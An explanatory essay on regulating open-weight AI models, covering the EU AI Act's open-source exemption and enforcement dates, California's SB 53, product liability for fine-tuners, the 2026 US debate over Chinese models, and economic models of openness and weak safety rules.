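The Commission does not count a licence as open if it forbids commercial use or requires companies above a certain size to obtain a separate licence. Models under the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences should qualify, while the largest open version of Qwen 3.8-Max probably does not because of its commercial restrictions. Moonshot's requirement that very large products display the name "Kimi K2.6" is harder to classify, because the Commission accepts licences that require credit but objects to restrictions that depend on the number of users. The Commission also allows narrow safety restrictions that are proportionate to a serious risk.

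A provider can sell hosting or support and keep the exemption if customers can freely use the weights without buying either. It loses the exemption if its own paid service is the only way to get the model. On that reading, Kimi K3.1 Pro could not have qualified during the 12 days when Moonshot sold access but had not yet published the weights.

Models with systemic risk don't qualify, and these probably include the best open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so its training would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained the much older Qwen2.5 on more tokens than that. But Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took only 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

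The systemic-risk duties are hard to apply to open-weight models. A provider must track and report serious incidents, but it can't see what happens on other companies' machines, so it would have to rely on hosts, customers and news reports.

### The timetable and the first enforcement

The AI Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for providers of general-purpose models. The later dates below come from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

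| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent |
| August 2, 2027 | The providers' duties for models released before August 2025 |
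| December 2, 2027 | Rules for most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover |

The December 2026 bans also apply to systems that weren't designed for such images, if a lack of reasonable safeguards lets people foreseeably and repeatedly produce them. A company that sells a fine-tuned version of an open image generator therefore can't assume the original developer's safeguards are still enough.

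The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems such as hiring agents start in December 2027. They don't apply to systems already on the market by then unless someone substantially modifies them later, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that retrained its hiring agent in 2028 might therefore have to comply, while a competitor that left an old one alone would not. This gives companies a reason to put off retraining, even when it would improve the agent.

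The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for model providers. It also supervises AI systems sold by the provider of the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). For example, the AI Office supervises a Qwen-based chatbot if Alibaba sells it, but a national authority does if the software firm sells it. Many authorities may therefore see products with the same inherited fault without knowing about each other's cases.

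The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) says the office prefers to start with informal talks but can also demand access to a model, require changes and, in serious cases, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that calls the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

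### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

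The law makes no exception for open weights, but its thresholds exclude many of the companies that release them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about a seventeenth of the computing power needed to qualify. Even if one of Moonshot's newer models qualifies, the company might not have to publish a framework, because its annualized recurring revenue was only $300 million in June.

Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but it seems that only the computing a developer uses itself is included. The software firm in the example would have to use about 70 million times as much to be covered. SB 53 therefore does not cover ordinary fine-tuners, and unlike the EU's Act, it has no separate rules for companies that deploy agents.

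### Who pays for the harm?

The Commission's guidelines don't cover liability, so a fine-tuner that stays below the one-third threshold can still be liable for damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

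Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer too. Where no product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. Because the test depends on what the modification does, a $13 training run could qualify.

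Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to advise patients, and the agent recommends a dangerous dose. If the fine-tuning removed the model's overdose warnings, the company is the obvious defendant. If the base model already confused two drugs, the company could argue that the defect lay in a part it hadn't modified. But that defence is weak if the company sells the finished product under its own name, because it is then the manufacturer of the whole product.

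The developer of the base model may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption would probably cover a university that publishes a model. It is less clear whether it would cover Alibaba, because Alibaba releases Qwen partly to sell cloud computing.

To work out which company is at fault, someone would have to ask the fine-tuned model and its base model the same questions and compare the answers. A patient can't do that without knowing which base model the company used. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, which could matter a great deal when a supplier is as secretive as Fin.

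The directive covers injury and damage to private property, but not money a retailer loses on bad refunds, so the retailer would have to rely on its contract with the software firm. If the retailer had downloaded and fine-tuned the model itself, it would usually have nobody to claim from, because open licences generally disclaim liability.

In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law, and courts haven't settled when an AI model counts as a product. Manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that someone else's unforeseeable modification caused the harm. That argument looks weak for open-weight developers because they publish weights partly so that people will modify them.

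### The American debate of 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open-weight models and calls this a strange place to draw the line.

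The criticism is fair, because early access is most useful for a model that nobody can take back. If the government finds a serious problem in a closed model after release, it can have the developer withdraw the model, as it did with Claude Fable 5. With open weights, a warning has to come before publication. Moonshot and DeepSeek would probably not have joined a voluntary American framework, but it could have covered American releases such as Amazon's Ergo.

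The US government was also considering restrictions on Chinese models. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises Axios reporting. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms by June 2026, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, officials discussed limiting government purchases and issuing security warnings, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it.

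Officials who favoured restrictions worried about China's growing influence in AI and accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling an American model. A restriction would punish Moonshot for the alleged copying by taking away its American customers. It would also reduce the risk that American companies come to depend on models that contain a backdoor or whose developers are answerable to the Chinese government.

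On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies replied in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argued that open weights increase competition and let customers control their own data. They also argued that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, because it creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They wanted the government to deal with unlawful copying through targeted legal remedies rather than broad limits on distillation.

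According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers can't control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Many of the signatories also had money at stake. The first to sign included chipmakers and cloud companies, which earn more when customers run models themselves. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, observed that none of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, though Microsoft does resell OpenAI's.

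Much of the letter defends open weights in general, but the proposed measures targeted only Chinese models. A ban on those models would not affect Ergo or gpt-oss, so most of the benefits the signatories described could remain. However, customers would lose the strongest open-weight models. A ban would also do little about misuse, because criminals would ignore it even if banks complied.

The US government did not ban Chinese open-weight models. In August, the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security that did not include open-weight AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. By mid-October, the government had still not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a narrower response that combines bans on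 government purchases, better technical defences against distillation and support for American open-weight models.

### How a definition of "open source" can change a release

An exemption for open models works like a penalty on closed ones, since a closed developer bears costs that an open one avoids. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how such a rule affects a developer and a specialist that fine-tunes its model.

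The regulator first sets a threshold, θ, for how open a model must be to count as open source, and a penalty, p, for falling short. The developer and the specialist then agree on δ, the developer's share of the revenue from closed access. Next, the developer chooses how open to make the model, ω, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). Finally, the specialist raises the model's quality from α₀ to α₁, and the revenue equals α₁.

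The developer's profit is

[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω),

minus p if ω is below θ. The first term is its income. As it opens the model, it swaps its share of the revenue for a smaller gain in reputation, ε. The other terms are the cost of documenting and releasing the model, and the cost of hosting it, where c is the running cost per unit of quality.

The specialist's profit is

[1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω.

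Dividing by ω makes adaptation cheaper when the model is more open. The specialist does best by choosing

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2.

Suppose the unadapted model would earn $100 million, which corresponds to one unit of quality. The revenue share is fixed at half, the gain in reputation is worth 10% of revenue, and running costs are 1%. The table gives penalties and profits in millions of dollars.

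| Threshold | Penalty | Developer's choice | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | Stays closed | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.2 | 15 | Stays closed | 34.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.2 | 30 | Opens to 0.2 | 23.7 | 61.6 |
| 0.5 | 30 | Stays closed | 19.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 60 | Leaves the market | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of 15 is a pure loss because the developer pays it without changing anything. At a threshold of 0.2, the developer opens its model only if the penalty exceeds 25.3, and the specialist then improves the model by 6%. Under the stricter definition, a penalty of 30 is no longer enough to make the developer open its model, and a penalty of 60 makes it withdraw. In the full theory, the companies also renegotiate their shares, so the specialist bears part of any penalty that fails to change the developer's behaviour.

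Both companies can gain when the base model is weak. Suppose the model would earn only $10 million by itself. If it stays closed and the companies share the revenue equally, the developer makes 4.9 and the specialist 5.0. If it is half open and the developer gets 90%, they make 6.7 and 9.2. But once the specialist had agreed to 90%, the developer could make 8.9 by keeping the model closed. With a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 3, the developer would make only 5.9 that way, less than the 6.7 from opening the model, so the specialist can trust it to do so.

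The numbers depend heavily on the assumption that releasing a better model costs more. Under it, fully opening the $100 million model costs $100 million, which seems far too high for publishing a file and its documentation. If release cost nothing, a penalty of just over 5.3 would be enough at a threshold of 0.2. Qiu and colleagues also leave out safety risks and competition between developers. Xu and colleagues include a competitor in their model, where the openness trap arises when a developer responds to a rule by raising its fee.

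In theory, the EU's exemption has little effect on the most capable models, because a developer whose model poses systemic risk has the same duties whether or not it publishes the weights. For smaller models, the exemption saves some documentation and the cost of a representative. That could influence a small developer, but it is probably too little to persuade a company that expects to earn millions from a closed model.

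### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Regulators also have to decide whether to put safety duties on the original developer, the fine-tuner or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak requirement on the fine-tuner alone can make the final product less safe.

The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both. The two companies then agree on how to share revenue. Next, the developer builds a model with a certain level of safety, and the specialist can raise that level or withdraw. In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety.

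Suppose each point of safety earns $1 million, which the two companies share equally, and a company that raises safety by x points spends (x²/100) million dollars. The example uses the paper's formulas but keeps the revenue shares fixed.

| Minimum safety | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Specialist 40 | 0 | 40 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
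| Specialist 60 | 5.2 | 60 | 29.7 | 0 |
| Developer 30, specialist 60 | 30 | 60 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 25 points to whatever it receives, so the developer knows that a safer base model makes the final product safer and more valuable. A minimum of 40 lets the developer spend nothing on safety, because the specialist will pay to reach 40 rather than lose the business. The developer's half of the revenue falls from $25 million to $20 million, but it saves $6.25 million on safety. The product ends up ten points less safe than it would be with no rule.

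In this example, any minimum between 37.5 and 50 backfires. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety but lets the developer shift most of the cost to the specialist. Both companies do better in the last row than with no rule. Neither would keep a private promise to spend that much, because each would gain by cutting back once the other had committed. The law makes the promise credible, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

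Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies in this simple game receive part of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist backfires. An open-weight developer that collects nothing from fine-tuners has no such income to protect, so in this game it spends nothing on safety even without a rule, and a rule for fine-tuners can't make it spend less. The result applies better to a developer that charges for access to its model or for fine-tuning on its own service.

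The theory also assumes that the specialist can only add safety, whereas real fine-tuning often removes it. And it treats the two companies' work as interchangeable, although a fine-tuner can easily restore refusals but can't filter dangerous biology out of data the model has already been pretrained on. Both points strengthen the case for putting duties on developers and fine-tuners, though not for the particular numbers in the example.

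The EU's rules will come closest to the risky arrangement for models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models have documentation and copyright duties but almost no safety duties, while companies that build high-risk systems on them will face safety requirements from December 2027. For larger models, the EU will place safety duties on both. California's SB 53 places duties only on developers.

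### Where enforcement can reach

Once a model's weights are public, authorities have to act mainly on the companies that use or distribute them. A government can order a hosting company to stop serving a model, just as it can order a closed developer to stop serving its own, because the host has a known address and has paying customers and machines it could lose. The government can also tell a bank to stop using an agent, or refuse to buy software built on a certain model. These measures work because such companies have more to lose than the model is worth to them.

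App stores can remove a product without affecting the model behind it. In January 2025, DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy after the country's data protection authority questioned the company, but people there could still download the weights.

An order against the original developer achieves less. If the AI Office asked Moonshot to recall Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could take down its own copy and stop selling access in the EU, but anyone outside the EU could keep sharing the weights. Hugging Face could remove a derivative without refusals, but its maker could upload the file elsewhere under another name.

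Enforcement also depends on knowing which model a company runs. If an authority found a dangerous fault in Qwen, it would want to warn every company whose agent is based on the model. Fine-tuners below the one-third threshold have no duty as model providers to document where their model came from, so the authority would have to ask each supplier or test agents for the fault one at a time.

A model's size greatly affects how easily an authority can identify who is running it. Most users of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model, depend on a host or cloud company that an authority can find, though a cloud company that rents out bare machines may not know what its customers run. An eight-billion-parameter model can run at home without a host, cloud company or app store, so an authority would usually learn of it only after other people noticed something the owner had done with it.
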